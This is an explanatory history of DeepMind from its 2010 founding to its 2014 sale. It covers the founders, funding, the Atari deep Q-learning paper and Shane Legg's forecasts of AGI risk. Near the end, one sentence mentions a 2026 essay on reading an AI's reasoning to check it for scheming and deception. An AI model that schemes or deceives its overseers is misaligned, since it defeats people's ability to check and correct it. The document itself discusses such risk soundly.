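# DeepMind from its founding to its sale to Google, 2010 to 2014

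## Who founded DeepMind, and what had it built before the sale?

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence. The company hired machine-learning researchers, and in December 2013 it published its main early result, a program that learned to play Atari video games from the picture on the screen. Google bought DeepMind the following month.

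Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a machine that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks a human can. The AI programs of 2010 were narrow. A chess program, for example, could only play chess. The physicist Mark Gubrud first used the term AGI in 1997, according to a 2023 profile of Legg in TIME, and Legg came up with it independently in 2002. Superintelligence means a machine far more capable than humans at almost all intellectual tasks. In *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article based on 25 mostly anonymous sources, the journalist Hal Hodson gives the usual reason for expecting AGI to lead to superintelligence, which is that a program can run on as many processors as its owners can buy, while a brain has to fit inside a skull.

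DeepMind's route to AGI combined neural networks and reinforcement learning. A neural network is a program made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results, and passes the total on. Training adjusts the weights until the last layer gives useful answers. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, with a numerical reward for good results. The program's only feedback is how the score changes, sometimes long after the move that mattered.

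In 2010 few researchers would admit to working on AGI. Hassabis (2019), in *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation*, recalled AI as a whole as "a very unfashionable area". Earlier researchers had tried to write down the rules of thought by hand, an approach popular in the 1980s and 1990s, but it had not delivered what they hoped. Legg told TIME that many people found talk of AGI and its risks "completely bonkers". Most AI researchers dismissed his forecasts, including the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who changed their minds only in 2023. That later change supports the founders' account, though founders do tend to remember themselves as outsiders.

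### The founders

Hassabis grew up in north London, took up chess at four and by 13 was the second-best player in the world for his age, by Hodson's account. He taught himself to program at eight. In 1988 he wrote a version of the board game Othello for his Amiga 500 computer, and it beat his younger brother. Fast Company Middle East's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis on the long game of AI* counts the program as his first achievement in AI. He finished school two years early, in 1992, and went to work for the games company Bullfrog, where he wrote *Theme Park*, a simulation in which the player designs and runs an amusement park. He then studied computer science at Cambridge and in 1998 started his own studio, Elixir. Its big project was an intricate political simulation called *Republic: The Revolution*. The studio eventually released a pared-down version to lukewarm reviews, and Hassabis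 closed Elixir in April 2005.

That year he began a PhD in neuroscience at University College London (UCL), on memory and imagination. His best-known finding was that people with amnesia also have trouble imagining new experiences, which suggests that the brain uses some of the same processes to remember and to imagine. Hodson notes that a team of Australian researchers questioned the PhD's findings in 2018. Charles Matthews, who taught Hassabis the board game Go at Cambridge, told Hodson that Hassabis at 20 already had a list of things to put in place before going into AI, and that Elixir was meant to teach him management. That may be true, but seven years at Elixir is a long time to spend learning management, and successful careers usually look more planned in hindsight.

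Legg, a New Zealander, became interested in AI when he read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* while working as a software engineer. He took its forecasts seriously enough to go back to university, and in 2003 he started a PhD at the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence Research in Lugano, Switzerland. His supervisor, Marcus Hutter, had devised AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent that no real computer could run in full. Legg finished his thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, in 2008 and moved to UCL's Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit as a postdoctoral researcher. He won a $10,000 prize on finishing the PhD, according to the Oxford Martin School's notice for a seminar he was to give while at UCL, *What can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial intelligence?* He meant to argue there that neuroscience now offered useful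 design ideas for AGI. Hassabis was reaching much the same view through his work in neuroscience.

Hassabis and Legg met at UCL in 2009, according to TIME. Mallaby (2026) writes in *The Infinity Machine*, a biography of Hassabis, that they bonded at a lecture that year in which Legg warned about superintelligence. This may have been a 2009 talk at the Gatsby Unit, mentioned on Legg's blog, about the singularity, the idea that machines able to improve themselves would set off an explosion of intelligence. It could also have been a public talk Legg gave in London on 31 October 2009. The outline of that talk, in *machine super intelligence 31st october* (2009), ends by asking whether building such a machine is a good idea. Mallaby spent more than thirty hours talking with Hassabis and also interviewed rivals, mentors and an estranged cofounder, according to the Council on Foreign Relations'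 *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*, so his account of the lecture probably relies on memories more than a decade old.

Suleyman came from social and policy work, not science. TIME describes him as a "progressive activist" and a childhood friend of Hassabis. Hodson writes that Hassabis, while still at school, told Suleyman that the world needed grand simulations to solve its toughest social problems. But the official Companies House register, *People for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED*, lists Hassabis as born in July 1976 and Suleyman in August 1984, so Suleyman was about seven when Hassabis left school. Either the conversation happened later or the story has been embellished. In a 2019 farewell note, where some generosity is to be expected, Hassabis called Suleyman a serial entrepreneur and credited him with a key role in getting DeepMind off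 the ground.

### The company

Hassabis pitched DeepMind before it legally existed. In August 2010 he spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, hoping to win over the investor Peter Thiel, with the company's name and logo on his opening slide. The company was incorporated on 23 September as Friars 2022 Limited, with a Cambridge solicitor as its director, according to Companies House's *Filing history for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED*. It changed its name to DeepMind Technologies on 15 November, the date that Hodson and most other writers give as the official founding. Hassabis replaced the solicitor as director on 7 December, and Suleyman became company secretary the same day. Legg and Suleyman joined the board only in December 2011, but this is weak evidence about who founded the company, since a founder need not be a director. Hodson writes that Hassabis founded it and the other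 two joined him as cofounders, while according to TIME all three founded it together.

DeepMind's mission was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. Hassabis meant the second half fairly literally, telling the *Observer* newspaper that he expected AGI to master cancer, climate change, genomics and macroeconomics, among other things.

The company set up in the attic of a terraced house on Russell Square, across the road from UCL. Many of its early recruits came from Europe, where Google and Facebook were paying less attention, and Hodson suggests that hiring such people early may have been DeepMind's greatest accomplishment. In job interviews, Legg talked about how soon AGI might arrive and what could go wrong. He told TIME he wanted to see how candidates reacted and whether they were comfortable thinking about things beyond the state of the art.

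Seven of the early researchers wrote the Atari paper: Volodymyr Mnih, Koray Kavukcuoglu, David Silver, Alex Graves, Ioannis Antonoglou, Daan Wierstra and Martin Riedmiller. None of the founders was a co-author. The paper's reference list gives some idea of the talent DeepMind had gathered. Mnih had a new PhD from Toronto, Graves had published with Hinton, and Kavukcuoglu had published with Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks. In 2005, Riedmiller had invented the method closest to the paper's.

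### Learning Atari from the screen

Games suited the company partly because of Hassabis's past, but also because a game's score provides a ready-made reward and a program can play thousands of times at no risk to anyone. Speaking at Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), Hassabis called games "the perfect proving ground" for DeepMind's early ideas.

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, December 2013) described a program that learned to play seven games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console. Combining neural networks with reinforcement learning was an old idea with a poor reputation. A program called TD-Gammon had used it to reach a superhuman level at backgammon some twenty years earlier, but attempts to repeat this in chess, Go and checkers were less successful, and many researchers concluded that backgammon was a special case. Others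 then showed that the combination could make a network's estimates diverge, never settling on stable values. Most researchers turned to simpler models that used features of the screen chosen by hand.

Mnih and colleagues gave their program only the picture, the score, a signal that the game had ended and the list of possible actions. They shrank each frame to a grey square of 84 by 84 pixels and stacked the last four frames together, because a single frame doesn't show motion, such as the direction of a ball. They fed this stack into a neural network with three hidden layers. The first two scan the image for local patterns, and the third combines the results. The output layer produces one number for each action the game allows, and games allow between 4 and 18 actions.

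Each of those numbers is an estimate of the action's long-run worth, written $Q(s,a)$, where $s$ is the situation and $a$ the action. "Worth" here means the total future reward the program can expect if it takes action $a$ now and plays as well as possible afterwards. Later rewards count for less, by a factor $\gamma$ (a number between 0 and 1) for each step of delay. The true values, $Q^*$, obey a rule called the Bellman equation:

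$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\right]$$

The value of an action is its immediate reward $r$ plus the discounted value of the best action $a'$ in the next situation $s'$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over whatever the game might do next.

Q-learning, a method that Christopher Watkins introduced in his 1989 PhD thesis, turns this rule into a way of learning. The program acts, sees the reward and the next screen, and computes a target

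$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta)$$

from its own current estimates, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. If the game ends at that step, the target is just $r$. The program then shifts the weights a little so that its old estimate moves towards the target. In its simplest form, with a small step size $\alpha$, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \,\bigl(y - Q(s,a;\theta)\bigr)\, \nabla_\theta Q(s,a;\theta)$$

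where the last term is the direction in which the weights must move to raise the estimate. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the network rates "move left" at 2.0. The program moves left and gains 1 point, and the best action on the next screen has a rating of 3.0. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the target is $1 + 0.9 \times 3.0 = 3.7$. The old estimate was 1.7 too low, so the weights shift to raise it. Over millions of such steps, news of a reward works its way back to the moves that led to it.

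DeepMind's program chose all its moves at random at the start of training, because a program that always took its top-rated action would never learn about the others. The share of random moves fell steadily to one in ten over the first million frames of training and stayed there for the remaining nine million.

The team used experience replay to address the remaining problem, stability. The program stored each step (situation, action, reward, next situation) in a memory covering the last million frames. For every update, it drew 32 stored steps at random instead of using the latest ones. This let it learn from the same experience many times. Random sampling also broke up the long runs of nearly identical frames that make learning inefficient. It weakened a feedback loop in which a program that favours moving left sees mostly the left side of the screen, learns mostly about that side, and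 may get stuck there.

Hodson compares this replaying to what Hassabis had told the Summit audience, that the brain learns by replaying experiences during sleep. The two are similar, but the paper contains no neuroscience. Mnih and colleagues credit experience replay to a 1993 report on robot learning by Long-Ji Lin and justify it on statistical grounds. They had no proof that the method would converge, but it never diverged in their experiments.

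The average scores below come from the paper. The column for earlier methods shows the better score from two programs, Sarsa and Contingency, which both used hand-designed features. The human score is one expert player's median score after about two hours of playing each game.

| Game | Random play | Best earlier method | DeepMind's program | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 |
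| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |

The program beat both earlier learning programs on every game, usually by a factor of two or more. DeepMind claimed a record on only six of the seven games because a rival program, which evolved its networks over generations, scored 1,720 in its best game of Space Invaders, against 1,075 for DeepMind's best. The rival used a hand-built object detector and relied on finding one fixed sequence of moves that happened to work.

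The program clearly beat the human expert at Breakout, Enduro and Pong, but fell short at the other four games. Mnih and colleagues call its Beam Rider score "close to human", which is generous, since it was 55 per cent of the expert's. It reached about 16 per cent of the expert's score on Space Invaders, 10 per cent on Q*bert and 6 per cent on Seaquest. They attribute these low scores to the games' need for a strategy that stretches over a long time. They may also have lowered some scores by simplifying the rewards during training. They counted every gain as 1 and every loss as −1, so the program received the same reward for a large gain as for a small one.

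DeepMind wanted general intelligence, so the scores mattered less than the fact that one design had produced all of them. The team used the same network layout and settings for every game, with one exception. The program normally looked at every fourth frame, but this made the blinking lasers in Space Invaders invisible, so for that game it looked at every third. The learning method carried over from game to game, but each game had its own network, trained from scratch.

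## What happened at the 2010 Singularity Summit, and who paid for DeepMind?

Hassabis and Legg both spoke at the Singularity Summit in August 2010. The trip led to DeepMind's first large investment, £1.4 million from Peter Thiel and his venture capital firm, Founders Fund. Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, was already giving money to the conference and to the Singularity Institute, the US nonprofit that ran it.

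The Institute was concerned with the dangers of AGI, but its conference drew a broader crowd. Forbes' *The Transhumanists* (2009) reported that more than 800 people attended the 2009 Summit in New York, where weekend tickets cost $498. The speakers included Kurzweil, the philosopher David Chalmers and Thiel, who had by then donated more than $100,000 to the Institute. Thiel's worry was nearly the opposite of the Institute's. According to Hodson, Thiel said in his 2009 talk that his biggest fear was that the singularity would take too long to arrive, because the world needed new technology to ward off economic decline.

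The 2010 programme was more mixed than Hodson suggests in calling the audience "messianic", a judgement based on talks such as "AI against Aging" and "Replacing Our Bodies". *(Some) Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up* (2010) lists a debate between the neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski and the biologist Dennis Bray on whether anyone would soon emulate biological systems realistically. Bray also gave a talk called "What Cells Can Do That Robots Can't".

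### Hassabis on the brain's methods

Hassabis told the audience that researchers had taken two mistaken routes towards AGI. Some had tried to write down all the rules a thinking system would need, but he believed the mind was too subtle to describe that way. Others wanted to copy the brain's physical networks into a computer, a job he compared in size to mapping every star in the universe. He also thought these researchers were studying the brain at the wrong level, like someone trying to learn how Microsoft Excel works by examining a computer's transistors.

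He proposed instead to borrow the brain's general methods of processing information, its software rather than its hardware. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which shows activity in the brain while a person does a task, had started to make those methods easier to study. As an example, he said recent studies showed that the brain derives general principles by replaying experiences during sleep, and that AI researchers should build programs that do the same.

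The strength of this argument depends on how much anyone knew about the brain's software in 2010. Hodson suspects that Hassabis was more confident than the science justified. The Excel comparison also raises some doubts about fMRI, which tracks blood flow in patches of tissue that each contain many neurons. That is a bit like working out what a computer is doing by feeling which parts of it are warm. But Hassabis only needed hints about which methods to try, not a full theory of the brain, and replay did prove useful in the Atari program.

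### Legg on measuring intelligence

Legg's talk, "Universal measures of intelligence", was about how to tell whether a program is becoming more intelligent in general or just better at one task. He had worked on this question for years with Hutter, his PhD supervisor. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) starts from the problem that "nobody really knows what intelligence is", especially in machines that differ greatly from people.

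Ordinary IQ tests don't help much. An IQ score compares a person with other people, but some machines might outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and the average machine gets better every year. Legg and Hutter therefore wanted an absolute scale. They took one idea from tests on animals. Experimenters can't explain a task to a rat, so they reward it for doing the right thing, and the same approach works for a machine that doesn't understand language. Reinforcement learning works this way. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that a low score may mean that the subject is bad at the task, or only that it was slow to discover what the task was.

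Their definition scores an agent (anything that acts and receives rewards) by its success across all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent and $\Upsilon(\pi)$, a capital upsilon, is its universal intelligence. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program could produce and whose rewards add up to at most 1. $\mu$ is one of these environments, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in it. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

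The weighting is a form of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Legg and Hutter point out that some human tests already rely on it. In Raven's progressive matrices, for example, the subject has to continue a sequence of shapes, and the right answer is the one that follows from the simplest pattern.

A toy example with three environments and made-up complexities shows how the sum works. In each environment, an agent presses one of two buttons on each of 100 turns and earns 0.01 for each correct press. One agent, the specialist, always presses left on prime-numbered turns and right on the others. The other, the learner, quickly picks up simple patterns but never works out the primes, so it ends up mostly pressing right when the correct button depends on them.

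| Environment | $K$ | Weight | Specialist's reward | Learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left always pays | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| Left pays on odd turns, right on even turns | 3 | 0.125 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Left pays on prime turns, right on the others | 6 | 0.016 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

The specialist scores $0.25 \times 0.25 + 0.125 \times 0.73 + 0.016 \times 1.00 \approx 0.17$. The learner scores about 0.36, more than twice as much, although it does worse in the hardest environment. Legg and Hutter wanted this result, because a program that can do only one clever thing is not generally intelligent.

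The result depends on the programming language, though. If a language had a built-in instruction for prime numbers, the third environment might take only 1 bit to write, while the first took 3 and the second took 4. Their weights would then be 0.5, 0.125 and 0.0625, and the specialist would now win by 0.58 to 0.53, even though neither agent had changed. A very odd language could make almost any specialist look intelligent, so the measure's neutrality depends on which language is chosen.

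No program can compute $K$ for every environment, and nobody can run an agent in infinitely many of them. At the Summit, Legg presented an automated test that he called an algorithmic intelligence quotient, or AIQ, which replaced the infinite sum with a sample of more than a thousand environments. He had tried it on Monte Carlo AIXI, a simplified version of AIXI that a real computer can run. He had done much of the work in the week before the talk.

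Legg did not specify the set of environments, saying that this would take a fifty-page paper. At least one attendee objected that without this information nobody could tell whether the test resembled the real world or favoured the kind of task Monte Carlo AIXI does well. The suspicion was reasonable, because Legg and Hutter had derived their measure from an earlier ranking of agents in which AIXI provably comes top, so an approximation of AIXI starts with an advantage. Legg gave two reasons for trusting his sample. The first was that different subsets of the environments produced roughly similar scores. This shows that the test was consistent, but a biased set would give consistent scores too. The second was that a person who tried some of the environments found a few easy, others very challenging and others too hard to understand, which shows only that the difficulty varied.

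Legg and Joel Veness, one of the developers of Monte Carlo AIXI, supplied the missing details in a 2011 paper. They wrote environments as programs in a very small programming language and generated the programs at random, so that short ones came up more often. If $p_1, \dots, p_N$ are the programs drawn, the estimate is a plain average of the rewards the agent earned:

$$\hat{\Upsilon}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{V}^{\pi}_{p_i}$$

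The weights $2^{-K}$ have disappeared because the sampling already applies them. A program one bit longer is half as likely to be sampled, so nobody has to compute $K$. This answered the complaint that the environments were unspecified, but it did not remove the dependence on the language, which was now one that Legg and Veness had picked.

### Did anyone talk about danger?

Neither founder's talk title mentions danger, and neither does Hodson's fairly full description of Hassabis's talk. Legg also sat on a panel called "Narrow and General Intelligence" with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, the evolutionary psychologist John Tooby and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute and had spent years warning about AGI. The danger of AGI may well have come up there, but we can't tell from the panel's title and line-up. Legg had raised it in London the year before, so the technical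 title of his talk is weak evidence of what he believed.

His formula measures how much reward an agent can get, regardless of whether the rewards are for anything good, so a very dangerous machine could score very highly. At least one person in the audience also worried that someone with more computing power than anyone had in 2010 could breed programs by keeping those that scored best on the test, and might end up with a superhuman intelligence that was unfriendly to people.

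### How the founders reached Thiel

Hodson writes that Hassabis spent a year trying to get an invitation to the Summit, and that the lecture was an "alibi" for getting a minute with Thiel. Hassabis declined to be interviewed for that article, but he later confirmed part of the story to the New York Times, saying "I was preparing for that meeting for a year" (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023, *Ego, fear and money*). He knew that Thiel loved chess and planned to use the game to approach him. They met at a cocktail party in Thiel's San Francisco town house, where Hassabis was pleased to find a chessboard in the living room.

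According to Metz and colleagues, Yudkowsky made the introduction to Thiel. *Book Review*, an essay on Mallaby's biography, gives a longer account in which Legg brought Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who then introduced them both to Thiel.

These accounts are reasonably consistent. A year before the Summit was 2009, when Hassabis met Legg, who already knew people in Yudkowsky's circle. Hassabis probably had the plan and Legg the connections, though Hodson's version leaves Legg out and makes the meeting look like the result of Hassabis's determination alone. Either way, an organisation worried about AGI helped DeepMind, which wanted to build it, find its first major investor.

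### The first round

Hodson reports that DeepMind raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from Thiel. Metz and colleagues also give £1.4 million for Thiel's share, which they convert to roughly $2.25 million. Huxiu's *DeepMind往事* (2026), a Chinese essay that draws on a biography of Hassabis and a documentary, says Thiel paid $2.3 million for nearly half the shares. These figures are for the same investment, as £1.4 million was worth $2.24 million at the exchange rate of about $1.60 to the pound. Mallaby rounded the amount further when he told the podcaster Tim Ferriss in June 2026 that Founders Fund got half the company for $2 million.

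The size of the stake is less certain. If $2.3 million bought nearly half the shares, the company was worth a little under $5 million, or about £3 million. At that price, the full £2 million would have bought two-thirds of DeepMind and left the founders with a third at most. The founders may have accepted that, the other investors may have paid more per share, or "half" may have been the combined stake of all the investors in the round.

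According to Mallaby, Luke Nosek, not Thiel, pushed hardest for the investment. Nosek was a Founders Fund partner who had been on the early PayPal team and had backed Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. By 2010 he was looking for the next Musk. The other partners disliked the idea of a company in London, and Nosek promised to fly over for the board meetings.

Accounts of Thiel's motives conflict. Hodson writes that Thiel believed in AGI even more fervently than Hassabis did. Huxiu says he didn't believe in AGI and probably invested because he liked bets that other people rejected. Mallaby, who interviewed Thiel, describes him as "kind of into it" but keeping his distance. Thiel told Mallaby that missionary entrepreneurs have one company in them, and that for Hassabis it was the one that would build AGI. Thiel seems to have invested more because of his judgement of Hassabis than because he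 believed in AGI, and Founders Fund's behaviour in the later rounds also suggests this.

### Musk and Tallinn

Hassabis met Musk about two years after the Summit, at a conference that Thiel's fund organised. Metz and colleagues describe a lunch in the SpaceX cafeteria at which Musk said he wanted to colonise Mars to escape overpopulation and other dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people there, which Musk hadn't considered. Raising the danger helped Hassabis get funding, whatever his reasons for doing so. Musk soon broke his informal rule against investing in companies he didn't run, so that he could be closer to the creation of the technology. Huxiu puts his investment at $5 million.

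Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, by his own account took no part in DeepMind's first funding round, though he is often wrongly named alongside Thiel as an original backer. His investment fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company.

Tallinn doubted that AI was a threat until March 2009, when he talked with Yudkowsky for four hours at a restaurant at San Francisco airport, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023). He then invested in AI companies, mainly to "displace money that doesn't care" rather than to make a profit. Cognitive Revolution's *Pausing the AI Revolution?*, the notes to a podcast interview with him, adds that he wanted to take part in decisions at organisations that might take too much risk. He was able to do this at DeepMind as a member of its board.

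Displacing money from careless investors only works if the company could have raised the same amount from someone else. Otherwise the careful investor just helps the company grow. A stake of 1 per cent can't have displaced much, so whatever influence Tallinn had probably came from his board seat. In 2023 he told Semafor that the plan had failed, because people at the AI companies were worried in private but avoided doing anything about it in public.

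### The later rounds

By late 2012 neural networks were suddenly in demand, which made DeepMind a less attractive investment for Thiel because the price had gone up and the idea was no longer contrarian. The other partners at Founders Fund were also asking what the product would be, with some reason, since DeepMind asked for a bigger cheque each time. Hassabis had a rough plan to design games that would pay for the research, but the question annoyed him. He told Mallaby that AGI would transform every product or make it obsolete, and that anyone who asked about a particular one hadn't understood what AGI was.

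Nosek kept assuring Hassabis that Founders Fund would lead the next round. At the last minute, the firm declined to lead the third round, though it still invested some money. The largest investment came from Hong Kong instead. Huxiu reports that DeepMind raised $25 million in that round, in 2013, including $13.6 million from Solina Chau, who represented the billionaire Li Ka-shing. Chau had co-founded the investment firm Horizons Ventures in 2002. The firm's own description, in Motherbase's *Horizons Ventures*, lists DeepMind among its early investments, along with Siri and Skype, and refers in general terms to science that can improve the future, but doesn't mention AI risk.

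| Round | Total raised | Known investors |
|---|---|---|
| First, 2010 | £2 million (about $3.2 million) | Thiel and Founders Fund, £1.4 million |
| Second, by late 2012 | About $9 million | Tallinn's fund; probably Musk, $5 million |
| Third, 2013 | $25 million | Horizons Ventures, $13.6 million; Founders Fund; Tallinn's fund |

The dollar figures for the second and third rounds come from Huxiu, a second-hand source. According to Huxiu, DeepMind had raised a total of $12 million by the end of the second round. Subtracting the first round leaves about $9 million for the second. Placing Musk in the second round is a guess based on the timing.

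If these figures are roughly right, DeepMind raised about $37 million before the sale. Musk and Tallinn are the two investors known to have acted out of fear of AI. Musk's $5 million is about a seventh of the total and Tallinn's share would add little, so most of the money came from people with other reasons for investing. Hassabis had to keep going back to them. According to *Book Review*, by the end he was spending half his time looking for funds in California and hated it.

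## How dangerous did Shane Legg think AGI was, and why did he help build it?

Legg considered AI the biggest risk of the century. In June 2011, when DeepMind was nine months old, he gave a "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" chance that AI would wipe out humanity within about a year of reaching human level. His writings from 2008 to 2011 suggest two reasons for building AGI anyway. He expected somebody to succeed by about 2028, and he doubted that anyone could make AGI safe without knowing how it worked.

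### The 2008 thesis

Legg ended his PhD thesis with a chapter on whether superintelligent machines were possible and whether building them was a good idea. He argued that they were possible mostly on physical grounds. A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on 25 watts, while a large supercomputer of the time could fill a room twice the size of a basketball court and draw 10 megawatts. The wires on a microchip were 20 times thinner than nerve fibres and carried signals 4 million times faster. Machines already flew higher and carried more than any animal, so he saw no reason why human intelligence should be the limit. This is a good argument that something could be more intelligent than a person, but it is little help in judging how hard it would be to find the right program, and Legg conceded that finding it might be beyond us.

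Legg discussed several ways of building AGI, including scaling down AIXI and simulating the brain. Another was to breed programs using his universal intelligence measure as the test, an idea that worried a member of the Summit audience two years later. Legg treated this as promising research, although he said nobody knew how well the measure would work for this purpose.

Legg's argument about the danger started from the intelligence explosion, which the mathematician I. J. Good had predicted in 1965, reasoning that designing machines is itself an intellectual task. Legg didn't claim that this would happen soon. He thought even a small probability justified preparing early, because the consequences would be so large and the preparation so slow. He pointed out that people had debated racial and gender equality for centuries and still hadn't settled these issues everywhere. If researchers waited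 until AGI looked imminent, they would have no time to think the issues through.

People often quote the chapter's remark that a superintelligent machine would come close to "absolute power". In context, the remark is a reason to prepare for superintelligence rather than to avoid building it. The phrase is from Lord Acton, who wrote that absolute power corrupts absolutely. Legg thought Acton was perhaps too pessimistic. He believed that "power amplifies intention", and he ended by saying that careful preparation might avert disaster and bring "an age of prosperity".

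Legg already had ties to the Singularity Institute. His PhD prize was named after the Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In his thesis, he called the US institute perhaps the leading organisation working on safe AI and listed Thiel among the speakers at its 2007 conference. But he also noted that no mainstream peer-reviewed journal had published any of Yudkowsky's work on Friendly AI, meaning AI designed to be reliably safe for humanity however capable it becomes.

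### Backing several teams

By August 2009 Legg openly disagreed with the Institute about how to build safe AGI. He wrote on his blog that, from the outside, the Institute seemed to think AGI was so dangerous that only one centrally coordinated project aiming at a provably correct design could produce anything safe. He thought that "betting on one horse, and a highly constrained horse at that" would almost certainly fail.

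Legg wanted the Institute to act more like a venture capital firm. It would fund several promising teams, drop those that made no progress and replace them with teams that had new ideas. General work on safety would go on in the background. Once one team began to make serious progress, the effort would shift to making that team's design as safe as possible.

The plan makes sense if other people are also trying to build AGI. A team that has to prove its design safe will probably be slower than a team that doesn't, and the proof is of little use if a careless rival finishes first. But the funder must recognise serious progress early enough to act, and must then have the power to make a successful team put safety first. Investors often don't have that much control. Tallinn tried something similar and, by his own account, failed.

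Legg didn't follow his own plan either. A year later he co-founded one of the teams.

### The Halloween Scenario

Legg's London talk of 31 October 2009 drew about fifty people to Birkbeck College. He built up over 43 slides to what he called the Halloween Scenario, a forecast for the early 2020s. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*, described it two days later. Legg made three assumptions:

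- Desktop computers capable of a petaflop, or $10^{15}$ calculations per second, would be widely available.
- Researchers would have powerful algorithms that explained and reproduced what deep belief networks do. These were a kind of neural network, then fashionable, that learns one layer at a time.
- Scientists would understand reinforcement learning in the brain fairly well.

He concluded that many groups would be working on AGI designs modelled on the brain, and that some would get results good enough to earn time on the largest supercomputers, which by then would be a thousand times faster than the desktops. Wood worried that an almost human-level program might suddenly become superintelligent when someone ran it on such a machine. Legg thought there would still be no practical theory of Friendly AI.

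The first assumption was true only if interpreted generously. Two of Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics cards, the fastest consumer model of 2022, together peak at about a sixth of a petaflop with standard single-precision numbers. They pass a petaflop only with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but good enough for many neural networks. The second assumption was partly right, because researchers did learn to train very powerful deep networks, but they used other designs, and deep belief networks fell out of use. The third was the least accurate, because although neuroscientists have good evidence that the brain chemical dopamine carries something like a reinforcement-learning error signal, they still disagree about exactly what the brain computes.

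Many groups did pursue AGI with enormous computers, as Legg had concluded they would, though mostly through language models that owe little to neuroscience. He was also right about Friendly AI, since developers in 2026 still could not prove beforehand that a system was safe. That year two Google DeepMind researchers, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, wrote an essay for the DeepMind Institute on the importance of being able to read an AI's reasoning to check it for scheming and deception. Such checks would matter much less if developers had a proof of safety.

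Wood considered two responses to the scenario. One was to move researchers from other AGI work into Friendly AI, which he thought would be very hard because so many independent groups were involved. The other was to find reasons to think AGI would take longer, but he called relying on that "reckless" given the progress he saw.

### Maybe 5 per cent, maybe 50

In June 2011 Legg answered emailed questions about the risks of AI. Asked how AI compared with other threats to humanity's existence, he called it "my number 1 risk for this century". He ranked an engineered pathogen a close second, though he said he knew little about that risk.

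Legg gave his best-known answer when asked how likely human extinction would be "as a result of badly done AI". He replied that humans would probably go extinct eventually and that technology would likely play a part, but that extinction within a year of human-level AI was very different from extinction within a million years. For extinction within a year, he wrote "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. Even 5 per cent is a very high chance of killing everyone, but his range may not be an estimate of the overall risk. The question assumed badly made AI, so the overall risk would be lower if he thought people had a fair chance of making AI well.

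He thought prolonged human suffering quite unlikely. A superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would, he expected, do it efficiently.

Legg was unsure how quickly a human-level machine would become superintelligent. He thought the team that built it would probably scale it up first, and that it would start to improve itself only after that. He thought this self-improvement could be very fast, or could be impossible because extra computing power might bring less and less extra intelligence.

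Legg wanted much more money spent on reducing the risks, but he thought the bigger obstacle was cultural. He expected serious study of AGI risk to stay on the fringe until people believed that human-level AI could arrive in their lifetimes. But he also saw a danger that by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, large companies or governments might "secretly panic" and start an arms race.

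When asked what milestone would mean human-level AI was within five years, Legg suggested a machine that could learn a really wide range of games from raw input and transfer its understanding between them. DeepMind's Atari program made some progress on learning games this way, but not on transferring understanding between them.

Legg kept talking to colleagues about the risks of AGI. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, told TIME that conversations with him had made her worry about her children's future. In *General Purpose Learning Machines*, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman (2015) wrote that they had long considered the safety and ethics of AI important. That is clearly true of Legg, although talking about the risks doesn't show that he reduced them.

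### Can safety work come first?

The interviewer also asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably friendly before trying to solve AGI. Legg called this "a bit of a chicken and egg issue" because researchers didn't agree on what intelligence was, how to measure it or how a human-level AI would work. They therefore couldn't say much about how to make one safe. He thought some theoretical questions were worth studying early, but that any abstract analysis would be "very shaky" without a concrete understanding of AGI.

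Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a similar point in a conversation with Tallinn published by GiveWell (2011). Karnofsky expected people working with computers to develop new tools for thinking about intelligence before anyone built AGI. He thought there was a good chance those tools would make the Singularity Institute's early work irrelevant.

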